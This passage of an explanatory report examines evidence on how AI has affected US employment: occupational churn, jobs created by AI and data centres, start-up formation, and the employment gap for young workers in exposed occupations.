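where sᵢ is the share of employment in group i. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, so these two groups contributed 1.7 and 1.4 points. Every point that one group loses, another gains, so the smallest share of workers who would have had to switch groups is half the index.

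On this measure, the years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable since the series began. The 2010s had less churn than almost any decade since the 1880s, though public worry about automation was high. The most volatile period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, the share in transport occupations fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars displaced railways, and professional and clerical work grew quickly.

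The picture changed when Deming and colleagues extended the data past 2019. Churn between 2010 and 2022 was greater than in any period since the 1970s, and it was slightly greater again when they ran the series to 2024. They point to four trends behind the increase:

- Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 points of employment share, while high-paid ones gained slightly more than 4. Before that, the middle had been shrinking while both ends grew.
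- Low-paid service jobs such as cleaning and food preparation, which had grown rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s, stopped growing after 2010.
- Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics went from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024.
- Retail sales lost 850,000 jobs between 2013 and 2023, while total US employment grew by 19 million.

Retail is the closest thing in their data to churn involving AI. Online sellers had used predictive AI since at least the mid-2010s to set prices, recommend products and manage stock, and they took business from physical shops. Over the same ten years, the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million, and the number of light delivery drivers grew by 29 percent, twice as fast as overall employment. Warehouse and delivery work probably added as many jobs as shops lost, though not necessarily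 for the same people or in the same towns. Any estimate of how much of this was due to AI, rather than online shopping in general, would be a guess.

The jump in the index after 2019 partly reflects the longer periods being measured. The calm period covers nine years, from 2010 to 2019, while the turbulent ones cover 12 and 14. If occupations had changed at a constant pace, a 14-year period would contain over 50 percent more churn than a nine-year one. The longer periods also include the pandemic, which sharply reduced food service and personal care work, and those jobs had only partly recovered by 2024. Deming and colleagues thought it was too early to see any direct effect of language models, and they left open whether the acceleration was a temporary result of the pandemic or an early sign of AI.

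### The Yale Budget Lab's comparison with computers and the internet

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, has tried to settle the question of timing. Its first analysis came out in October 2025, by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues, working with the Brookings Institution. They used a *dissimilarity index*, which is close to Deming and colleagues' measure but halved:

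D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ(now) − sᵢ(start)|

Suppose a workforce of 100 goes from 30 clerks, 20 engineers and 50 carers to 27, 23 and 50. Ignoring sign, the changes add up to 6, and D is half of that as a share of the workforce, or 3 percent. Three people would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix.

The lab compares the change in the index since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the changes after computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. If AI were unusually disruptive, the index should be rising faster now than it did in those two periods.

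The Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the US has been changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this was "not a large difference and predates the widespread introduction of AI" (quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, 2025). Nolan (2025) reports that most of the shifts were under way in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. That fits Deming and colleagues' finding of an acceleration after 2019, and it is the strongest argument against crediting generative AI with the recent rise in churn. The team's own summary, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, says that employment in the jobs at greatest risk of automation should have fallen if AI were automating work at scale, but that the labour market was broadly stable over 33 months.

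A year later the result was much the same. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the occupational mix still did not clearly follow AI's arrival. This is more informative than the 2025 result because by 2026 many more people were using AI at work and the systems were far more capable.

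Computers changed occupations a lot over a working lifetime but very little in any three-year period, so a similar path for AI would still mean substantial change. Deming and colleagues found that secretaries, typists and other front-office staff fell from 5.8 percent of US jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024. The Yale comparison is therefore good evidence against a sudden upheaval but weak evidence about the eventual size of the change.

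New graduates are a sensible group to check for early signs of trouble, since an employer that needs fewer people can stop recruiting. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026 because this might be the first year with enough AI use at work to have an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped searching but said they wanted a job raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this wider rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

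However, unemployment rates can miss a shift in which jobs young people get. Matty Smith's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) summarises a Stanford study that also found no widespread displacement but estimated a 19 percent employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed jobs.

### Exposed and less exposed industries

Esposito and Zhang ran a more direct test. They used the official job-flow series to compare 72 industries by how exposed their workforces are to language models. They compared each industry with others in its own sector.

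Between the end of 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, workplaces that were open before ChatGPT had a net loss of jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment. The quarterly pace was no faster than in 2019–22, and new workplaces more than made up the loss. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the loss was 1.1 percentage points larger, but with a standard error of 1.9 this difference is not statistically significant. More exposed industries also did not add more jobs at new workplaces.

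The estimate of 1.1, with a standard error of 1.9, is statistically indistinguishable from zero and from some fairly large effects. The 95 percent range runs from a loss about 2.6 points smaller to one about 4.8 points larger for each standard deviation of exposure, and the upper end is more than a third of the entire 13.6 percent. The test therefore rules out little besides a very large difference between industries. It also estimates only a relative effect, so the result would be zero if AI had raised job destruction by the same amount in banks, hospitals and building firms.

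Business formation, which comes before hiring, shows signs of an increase. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2026 study by Marchesi and Tang in which business formation rose by more than 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help most with the tasks of starting a firm. Another study, by Bena, Bian and Giannetti, put the increase at about 20 percent. The new firms tend to be small. If they survive and hire, job creation at new workplaces in exposed industries should rise over the next few years and appear in the official series.

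### No effect, a slow effect or a change inside jobs

Taken literally, the flat figures mean that AI has so far neither destroyed nor created many jobs. Critics sometimes underrate this position, because the occupational data should reveal a big effect even where job flows can't. About 166 million Americans have jobs, so if AI had moved a million people a year from one broad group of occupations to another, 1.8 percent of workers would have switched within three years. That is about the same share of workers as sales occupations lost in the decade to 2022. A shift of that size should have bent the Yale lab's line upwards after 2022, unless some other change cancelled it.

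The effect is unlikely to be exactly zero. Esposito and Zhang cite a study of nearly all US job advertisements up to March 2025, which found that postings for routine roles fell by 13 percent after ChatGPT's release, while postings for analytical, technical and creative roles rose by 20 percent. Advertisements aren't hires, and the study also has timing problems. But together with the Stanford gap for young workers, it suggests a modest redirection of hiring that would take years to show in employment totals.

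Slow adoption is a good reason to expect any effect so far to be too small to detect. In the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 percent in mid-2024, according to survey figures in Esposito and Zhang's paper. Only 24 percent of firms were using AI by October 2026, and many people who use it at work are probably doing so on their own initiative, which changes how they work more than how many people their employers have on staff. In the slow-diffusion version of Esposito and Zhang's model, hired hours dip by about a quarter of a percent, far less than the 72-industry test could detect.

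A slow effect and no effect look alike in payroll data, so anyone who claims a slow effect should say where it would appear first. Esposito and Zhang expect it to appear within occupations, and in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, before industry totals move. The evidence there is currently mixed. The Stanford gap supports a slow effect, while Fairlie and Wu's findings on graduates count against one.

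AI may also be changing people's work without causing them to change jobs. A lawyer who used to draft contracts and now checks AI drafts has the same title and employer, so none of the series in this section would record the change. The data can miss even a change of title, because Deming and colleagues' 20 groups are so broad that a programmer who becomes an AI engineer stays in the same one. If Berger is right that most of the upheaval will come within occupations, measured churn could stay low for a long time.

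EconoTimes reports that Furman, the former head of the Council of Economic Advisers, regards analysis and writing as more exposed to AI than meetings, testimony and persuading officials. An economist at the council could therefore lose half of the old tasks and keep the job. Casey Mulligan, who also worked at the council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, worries about where senior staff would come from if the junior posts went. These are three people's impressions of one small profession, and official series cannot confirm or contradict them because the series record only whether a post exists and who leaves or fills it.

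## How many jobs building, selling, installing and repairing AI has created

Official job-flow statistics do not record why an employer added a job, so estimates of the jobs AI has created come from online profiles, job advertisements, surveys and comparisons with past trends. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (September 2026) gives the most widely quoted estimate, around 1 million new US jobs, or about 0.6 percent of the 163 million Americans in work. Spread over three years, those jobs would be about 1 percent of the roughly 30 million that private employers create each year, so job-flow statistics cannot confirm or refute the estimate.

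### Developing AI

LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) counts 1.3 million new AI jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025. Most of them, 774,000 or 59 percent, are for data annotators, who label training data and judge models' answers. The other 533,000 are for AI engineers, heads of AI, forward-deployed engineers and "AI forensic analysts".

Some of the 1.3 million jobs came from growth in kinds of work that already existed, which still counts as job creation. LinkedIn exaggerates when it says these roles did not exist five years ago. People labelled images for machine-learning researchers long before that, and the Census Bureau added "artificial intelligence specialist" to its index in 2000.

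Companies that train large AI models employ few people. LinkedIn puts their average staff at 2,400 and the median at 800, after growth of 92 percent in a year. Big technology companies averaged 128,000 employees and grew by 8 percent. On those averages, a model developer added about 1,150 people in the year and a big technology company about 9,500. Model developers' small staffs fit the earlier point that a company develops a model only once, however many people use it.

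Much annotation is contract work, like the work micro1 organises, so neither Business Employment Dynamics nor JOLTS counts it. Both would count an annotator on the staff of an outsourcing firm, but only as an employee of a business-services company.

Contract work also makes the figure of 774,000 hard to interpret, because LinkedIn's count does not include hours or pay. Someone may annotate for a few hours a week alongside another job, or work for three platforms at once. If these annotators averaged 10 hours a week, they would do as much work as about 200,000 people on a 38-hour week. A Wall Street Journal passage reprinted by Human Progress says the new AI jobs range from senior strategy posts to hourly work, so an average wage for all of them would not mean much.

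### Selling and installing AI

Companies that buy AI need people to choose a system, connect it to their data and software, and change how staff work. Software suppliers now send forward-deployed engineers to do this on the customer's premises. LinkedIn reports that the number of people in this role has grown 42-fold since 2023, and the number of AI engineers 13-fold. But these multiples can come from very small starting numbers. A role that grows 42-fold from 200 people employs only 8,400, and the smallest role in LinkedIn's global count has about 9,000.

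Employers advertise about twice as many jobs for AI engineers, and for people to lead AI work, as they did in 2023–24, according to LinkedIn data reported by The Economist. That is far less than 13-fold growth, partly because the comparison starts later and partly because it counts advertisements rather than people in jobs. AI consultants are also among LinkedIn's fastest-growing jobs, according to Outlook Business' *AI Roles Lead LinkedIn's Fastest-Growing Jobs in 2026*, but a growth ranking does not show how many there are.

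A broader US count comes from Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation. He used career histories, mostly from LinkedIn, to find jobs that would not exist without AI, including jobs at companies built around AI and AI-specific roles at other companies. According to The Economist's report on this preliminary research, these make up roughly 1 percent of professional jobs, or on the order of 1 million. The share is 4 to 5 percent in computer occupations and in life sciences, where some researchers use AI to look for new drugs.

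These two numbers are consistent only if there are about 100 million professional jobs, which is 60 percent of all US employment. Either Levanon's definition of "professional" is very broad or someone rounded one of the figures heavily, so the 1 million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Even if a job would not exist without AI, the person doing it might have had another one. A saleswoman at an AI company might otherwise sell accounting software, and a bank that appoints a head of AI may leave another senior post empty. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce-data company, finds that the rate at which people move into AI roles from other careers has grown fast since 2023. Many come from research, data analysis and engineering, where opportunities outside AI have been declining. So some of the growth in AI jobs probably comes from employers redirecting their hiring, which adds to churn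 but does little for total employment.

### Building data centres

Goldman Sachs estimates that annual spending on the equipment and buildings AI needs is about $500 billion higher than in 2022, according to The Economist. Spending on data-centre construction is more than $75 billion a year, nearly 60 percent higher than a year earlier. Electricians wire the data centres, other specialists install the cooling, and grid engineers connect the buildings to the power supply.

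The Economist estimated these jobs by tracking employment in five industries at the centre of the building boom, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing. Since 2023, it has grown by roughly 320,000 more than expected from trends in construction and manufacturing. The magazine accepts that power-grid upgrades and the building of other factories explain some of the extra growth.

In the year to June 2026, average hourly earnings rose by more than 13 percent in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8 percent among electrical contractors, but workers are still hard to find. When Donald Leavens, an economist at the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, asked the head of a transformer factory what help she needed most, she asked whether he could run one of her production lines.

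The shortage is good for these workers, but it makes the 320,000 figure less convincing as a net gain. When few suitable people are out of work, a contractor building data centres has to hire many of its staff from other employers. Someone who leaves a housebuilder for an electrical contractor adds one job to the five industries and slightly lowers the construction trend that The Economist uses for comparison. The above-trend count therefore rises even if the housebuilder never fills the vacancy and total employment stays the same.

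### Running and repairing data centres

Once a data centre opens, technicians replace failed equipment, maintain the cooling and power systems, and install new servers. LinkedIn reports more than 600,000 net new data-centre jobs worldwide in about a year. The Economist cites a LinkedIn estimate of nearly half a million in the US between 2023 and 2025.

Many of these jobs are not in repair. LinkedIn includes work away from the site, and its ten most common roles among new hires include software engineers and data specialists. The table groups all ten roles.

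| Roles | Share of data-centre hires (%) |
|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | 12 |
| Data, operations and facilities technicians, and operations specialists | 8 |
| Data-centre engineers | 9 |
| Data specialists, and system, software and network engineers | 12 |
| All other roles | 59 |

Jobs in the first two rows don't usually require a degree. If their share of net new jobs matched their share of hires, they would account for almost 100,000 of the nearly half a million net new US jobs. The number of hands-on jobs could be higher, because some of the other 59 percent may also involve maintenance.

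Installation and maintenance jobs at data centres advertise wages about 40 percent higher than comparable work elsewhere, according to figures from the jobs website Indeed cited by The Economist. In the United Kingdom, the training company Learning People quotes an average salary of £51,539 for such roles, based on data from the job board Adzuna. That is 20 percent above the average for all UK jobs. Indeed also found that data-centre vacancies more than doubled in two years while vacancies overall fell.

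### What The Economist's million contains

The 320,000 jobs in data-centre industries are about a third of The Economist's estimate. Most of the rest are roughly 730,000 jobs for engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists, the professions closest to AI. Together, the two groups total 1.05 million jobs. The magazine estimated the 730,000 by comparing growth in these professions since 2022 with growth in professional employment overall.

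Suppose the AI-related professions employed 8 million people in 2022 and have since grown by 12 percent, adding 960,000 jobs. The number of those jobs above trend depends heavily on how fast the professions would have grown without AI.

| Assumed growth without AI (%) | Jobs above trend |
|---|---|
| 2 | 800,000 |
| 3 | 720,000 |
| 6 | 480,000 |
| 9 | 240,000 |

Professional employment overall is probably too low a benchmark. Deming and colleagues found that jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were growing faster than others well before ChatGPT, so some of the extra growth since 2022 would have happened anyway. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, which made 2022 a high starting point, so growth since then may look weaker than it was.

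The benchmark also falls if AI reduces employment in other professions, which raises the count of jobs "created". In the example, suppose professional employment would have grown by 4 percent without AI but grew by only 3 percent because AI replaced some accountants and writers. The above-trend count would rise from 640,000 to 720,000 with no additional engineers.

The professions in this group also include many people who do not build or install AI, such as a developer who uses it to write banking software faster. The Economist regards this kind of productivity gain as a source of jobs too. It notes that between 2023 and 2025 employment rose by about 11 percent among paralegals and 6 percent among market-research analysts, against an average of around 2.5 percent. Those increases are consistent with the argument that cheaper services can raise demand enough to increase employment, but they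 don't show that AI was the reason.

AI-specific work appears to account for less than half of the 730,000, based on Levanon's figures. More than 6 million Americans work in computer-related occupations, and 4 to 5 percent of 6 million is 240,000 to 300,000. The remaining growth must come from higher demand for other software and engineering, or from causes unrelated to AI. The Economist says AI will not have created all of these jobs.

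Its two parts can overlap because one counts jobs by industry and the other by occupation. An electrical engineer at a company that makes transformers could be counted in both. The overlap is probably small, since most people in the five industries work in trades or production.

### Why the counts cannot be added

LinkedIn also estimates that AI created about 640,000 AI-specific jobs in the United States between 2023 and 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal, this figure comes from job postings and leaves out temporary data-centre construction work. The same job can appear in several estimates, so adding this figure to LinkedIn's data-centre jobs, Levanon's 1 million and The Economist's total would give about 3.2 million, a serious overcount. The table shows which counts would probably include each of six kinds of worker.

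| Worker | The Economist | LinkedIn, AI-specific | LinkedIn, data centres | Burning Glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineer at a bank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software developer at an AI company | Yes | Only if the role is AI-specific | No | Yes |
| Software engineer hired for a data centre | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Electrician wiring a data centre | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| Salesperson at an AI company | No | No | No | Yes |
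| Freelance data annotator | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |

The estimates use different data sources as well as different definitions. Job postings include positions that employers never fill, and one advertisement can cover several openings. Career histories are self-reported, so a change of title from "data scientist" to "AI engineer" may look like a new job. The Economist's figures cover total employment in an industry or profession. They avoid these problems but can't separate the effect of AI from other influences.

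LinkedIn's and Levanon's counts also rely on similar data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. LinkedIn has a commercial interest too, since its report recommends its own hiring products for filling AI roles. Still, it is safe to conclude from any of these sources that developing, installing and housing AI has created several hundred thousand US jobs. A total near 1 million is plausible only if AI caused much of the above-trend growth in software and engineering.

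None of the counts subtracts the jobs AI has removed, so they measure job creation in selected places, not net employment change.

### Jobs in new firms

AI may also create jobs by making it easier to start a business. Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, rated US industries by how much AI can help with their tasks, and found that after ChatGPT's release more new firms appeared in the industries with higher ratings. A University of Chicago dissertation, *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), extends this work by scoring how well AI can help with the early stages of starting a firm. It derives the score by running language models over business handbooks and case studies, and checks it against a survey of 582 new entrepreneurs.

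New firm formation rose by more than 10 percent in industries better suited to AI, and the new firms there were more likely to survive and grew faster. Most of the increase in formation came in industries where founders need to experiment a lot, which suggests that AI makes it cheaper to test a business idea.

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) measured industries' exposure to AI using data on the tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for. Start-up formation rose by about 20 percent overall in more exposed industries relative to less exposed ones. The gap appeared in the first quarter of 2023 and then widened. Some of the start-ups used AI to run a conventional business, while a growing share sold new products built on AI. Employment in new firms rose by 7 percent and average earnings by 5 percent, again relative to less exposed industries.

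The 7 percent rise in employment is hard to reconcile with another finding by Bena and colleagues, that exposed start-ups began with 25 percent fewer employees. If 20 percent more firms each had 25 percent fewer staff, new firms would employ 10 percent fewer people. For employment to rise by 7 percent, average size can have fallen by only about 11 percent. The findings probably differ because they cover different firms. The 7 percent comes from census records of firms up to a year old, while the 25 percent seems to come from a database of innovative companies, which are more likely to replace staff with software.

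A gain of 7 percent is also small next to the whole economy. New firms added an average of 2.8 million US jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, according to Esposito and Zhang. If new firms still added that many, and every industry gained as much as the highly exposed ones, the gain would be just under 200,000 jobs a year.

Existing start-ups have meanwhile cut jobs. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. They estimate that a start-up whose tasks were all exposed to AI would have cut employment by 8 percent. The average start-up had 31 percent of its tasks exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5 percent. The cuts began within two quarters of ChatGPT's release and fell mainly on junior staff.

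Gupta and colleagues then looked at whole markets, defined as an industry within a state. More exposed markets had 6 percent more new start-ups, but the average start-up was 4 percent smaller. Once they included the losses at existing start-ups, the net effect on employment was close to zero, and the share of managerial and senior jobs rose by half a percentage point. This is churn without net loss on a small scale, although the people who lost junior jobs did not necessarily get the new senior ones. The study also covers only the kind of companies that seek venture capital, which had about 11 employees on average.

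The pattern is similar in China. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) attributes about 51,000 extra new firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms, to ChatGPT's release in places that already had strong AI skills. The extra firms were all small. Fewer large firms started up in the same places, and slightly fewer firms of any size entered construction and manufacturing. The number of new firms is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs were created unless the size of those firms is known.

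Bena and colleagues used US applications for tax numbers as an early sign of business formation, but these applications have the same weakness, since many applicants never hire anyone.

### What workers report

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. He reports the results in Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* About 6 percent said they had landed a job since 2023 that did not exist before AI. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI, and about 9 percent said they had won a promotion or advancement related to it.

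Subtracting 3 from 6 doesn't show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. The survey included only people in work, so it missed anyone who lost a job to AI and had not found another. People who moved from one job to another could report a gain, although their move may have left total employment unchanged. Someone who lost a job to AI and then found a new kind of job would count in both groups.

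The numbers are also far too large to be literal counts of jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) gives US employment as 163.2 million in September, and 6 percent of that is 9.8 million people. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 8 to 12 million, and even the lower end is eight times The Economist's estimate. Although the question gave AI data labeller and AI compliance specialist as examples, many respondents must have defined new jobs more loosely, for instance by including existing occupations with AI added to the duties.

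The figure of 3 percent who reported losing a job has a similar problem, since it would represent 4.9 million people. As Dixon acknowledges, workers often can't tell whether AI was responsible. The survey is better evidence that most workers don't connect AI with any change of job. More of them linked it to a promotion than to a new job or a lost one, which fits the view that AI has so far changed work within careers more than it has moved people between them.

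### How long the jobs will last

Data-centre construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building. Suppose companies start 50 data centres a year, and each needs 1,000 builders for two years and then 100 permanent staff. Construction employs a steady 100,000 people, while permanent jobs grow by 5,000 a year and reach 50,000 ten years after the first buildings open. If companies then started no more data centres, all 100,000 builders would need other work within two years, and permanent jobs would level off at 60,000.

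If the data-centre boom ended, electricians and cooling engineers could find other work, provided there was demand for them in housing, factories or power lines at the time. But a count of these jobs taken in 2026, when data-centre construction is growing by nearly 60 percent a year, is a poor guide to how many will exist in ten years.

The amount companies spend on AI is a poor guide to the number of US jobs it creates. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) says that US data centres import most of their high-tech hardware, and estimates that data centres and related spending produced 80 percent of the growth in US private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. That measure includes imports, so a server made in Taiwan adds to it even though most of the jobs in making the server are abroad. The Cato Institute notes that such hardware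 has entered the country almost free of tariffs since President Trump exempted it in mid-2025.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US gross domestic product by only about 0.3 percent, with most of the money going on imports. If employment had risen in the same proportion, that would be about 500,000 jobs. This crude estimate is of the same order as The Economist's 320,000 and far below what one might expect from $500 billion of extra spending. AI's share of the spending is uncertain because the big cloud companies' investment figures include projects unrelated to AI (Federal Reserve, 2026).

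Installation work may grow further, since most US firms had not adopted AI by October 2026. Firms will also need help again when they replace their systems. But AI agents already do much of the coding that connects one piece of software to another, so each installation could need fewer people.

Annotation may be the least secure of these jobs. Annotators supply judgements that models can't yet make reliably, and AI companies already use models to grade other models' answers. Harder tasks may create demand for more specialised annotators, such as doctors and lawyers, even as routine labelling declines. The growth of annotation work has been hard to see in official statistics, and a fall would be equally hard to see.

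## How many jobs AI has removed, and whether the losses add up

Nobody can count the jobs AI has removed, because an employer that uses AI instead of hiring leaves no record of the job it would have filled. So researchers compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, or current employment with its earlier trend. They find losses in some occupations and some small firms, but losses are much harder to find across whole industries or the whole economy.

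### Young workers in exposed occupations

The Stanford estimate of a 19 percent employment gap for young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million US workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to language models.

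Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 workers of that age they had in 2022, the two exposed groups now have about 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 or so they would have if they had grown as fast as the other three.

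Earlier versions of the paper reported 13 percent and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a regression that adjusts for shocks to each firm. The gap was already 15 percent on the simpler measure in July 2025, so it has widened less than the headlines suggest.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 percent across the whole sample and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of widespread displacement.

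The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left those jobs fell at least as much as in less exposed jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

They also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task itself (automation) from those where it mostly helps a person do it (augmentation). For the youngest workers, each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10 percent lower employment. Augmentation showed no such decline, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with 2.4 percent higher employment. Autor and colleagues found the same split in earlier technologies.

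### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that most of the decline has little to do with AI. Their main objection is that vacancies in a dataset of 238 million US job advertisements peaked for the most exposed occupations in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March. Information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

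The decline also seems too fast for AI to have caused it. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until that August, and in late 2023 fewer than 6 percent of large US businesses reported using AI to produce goods or services.

Iscenko and Curto Millet show how a hiring freeze at all ages can reduce employment only among the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers hire nobody and lay off nobody. A year later there are no 22-year-olds, so the 22–25 group has shrunk by a quarter. The 26–30 group is the same size as before, because the 25-year-olds have moved into it. Job advertisements are consistent with this explanation, since those for junior and senior posts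 in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the estimate for the most exposed young workers hardly changed, moving from −17.9 to −17.8 percentage points. That test is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Stronger evidence against an interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening for more than three years, including after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

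The pandemic complicates the comparison too. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the pandemic gain and about 17 are a loss relative to 2018–19. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also finds a decline that began too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

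Adjusting for education changes the estimate much more than adjusting for interest rates. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap from 18 to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 to 6 points, which is not statistically significant. But the adjustment could remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the knowledge that degrees teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as a range and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the early decline, and AI is a more plausible cause of what has happened since 2023.

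### Why a gap between groups doesn't give a total

The 19 percent is a relative effect, which is compatible with very different changes in total employment. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs exposed to AI and 100 others. In every row below, the exposed jobs end up 10 percentage points behind the others.

| What happens | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers lose jobs and find no others | 90 | 100 | −10 |
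| Those who lose exposed jobs move into other work | 95 | 105 | 0 |
| AI raises demand only for other work | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Job losers cut their spending, which costs other people their jobs | 85 | 95 | −20 |

A study that estimates only the gap can't distinguish these cases. The ADP data show levels, and the pattern for young workers is closest to the second row. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so their 11 percent decline reduced the age group's employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the other occupations offset about 4 points of that loss, so the age group's total employment fell 1.9 percent.

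*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar relative decline in the government's household survey up to September 2026, and adds that this "does not identify a general loss of young employment". Its measure combines three comparisons: workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, the most exposed fifth of occupations with the rest, and the present with an earlier period. The result would also turn negative if employers hired more people in their thirties and forties for exposed jobs and kept the same number of young workers.

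The number of missing jobs implied by the ADP gap depends on what would have happened without AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a little under a tenth of the sample. If the country looked like the sample, at most 16 million of the 163 million Americans in work would be in that age group, with about 9 million of them in exposed occupations in 2022. If young employment in those occupations would otherwise have grown by 10 percent, as it did in other occupations, about 2 million jobs are missing. If it would have stayed level, 1 million are missing. If young people who were not hired for exposed jobs took other ones, the loss is only the 1.9 percent fall in total young employment, or about 300,000 jobs.

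All three figures are probably too high, because ADP's clients include few very small firms and have a larger share of exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 percent in ADP's data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap was 2.2 percent and not statistically significant.

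The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 percent. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing about 25 points faster than the least exposed ones, while ADP shows them falling behind. Young people whom banks and software firms didn't hire may have found office work in hospitals, schools and government, which would be churn without net loss. But the Census Bureau has revised how it weights the survey, and without the weights that sector's gap shrinks by 13 points, so the discrepancy is only weak evidence that workers moved.

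Exposure scores also add uncertainty because different measures disagree about which jobs AI affects, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out. The result for young workers holds up fairly well, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and employment of the most exposed young workers fell by 10 to 13 percent on each.

### What employers advertise for

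Job advertisements, which cover workers of all ages, fell by 13 percent for routine roles after ChatGPT's release and rose by 20 percent for analytical, technical and creative ones, according to FoxxeLabs' *Task Concentration Over Job Apocalypse*. *Displacement or Complementarity* (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025) similarly finds that employers want fewer workers and fewer skills in structured office work, and more of both in jobs where people work with AI. Postings fell most in finance and technology, according to *Enhance or Eliminate*, a Harvard Business School article about that research.

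The net change in job postings depends on how many postings each group had to begin with, so a 13 percent fall for routine roles and a 20 percent rise for the other group do not mean that AI has raised demand for workers by 7 percent. Total postings would rise by 3.5 percent if routine roles made up 50 percent of them at the start, fall by 3.1 percent if they made up 70 percent, and stay the same if they made up about 61 percent.

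Both percentages may also partly reflect forces other than AI, such as interest rates, which began their sharpest rise in four decades in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

### Firms that adopt AI

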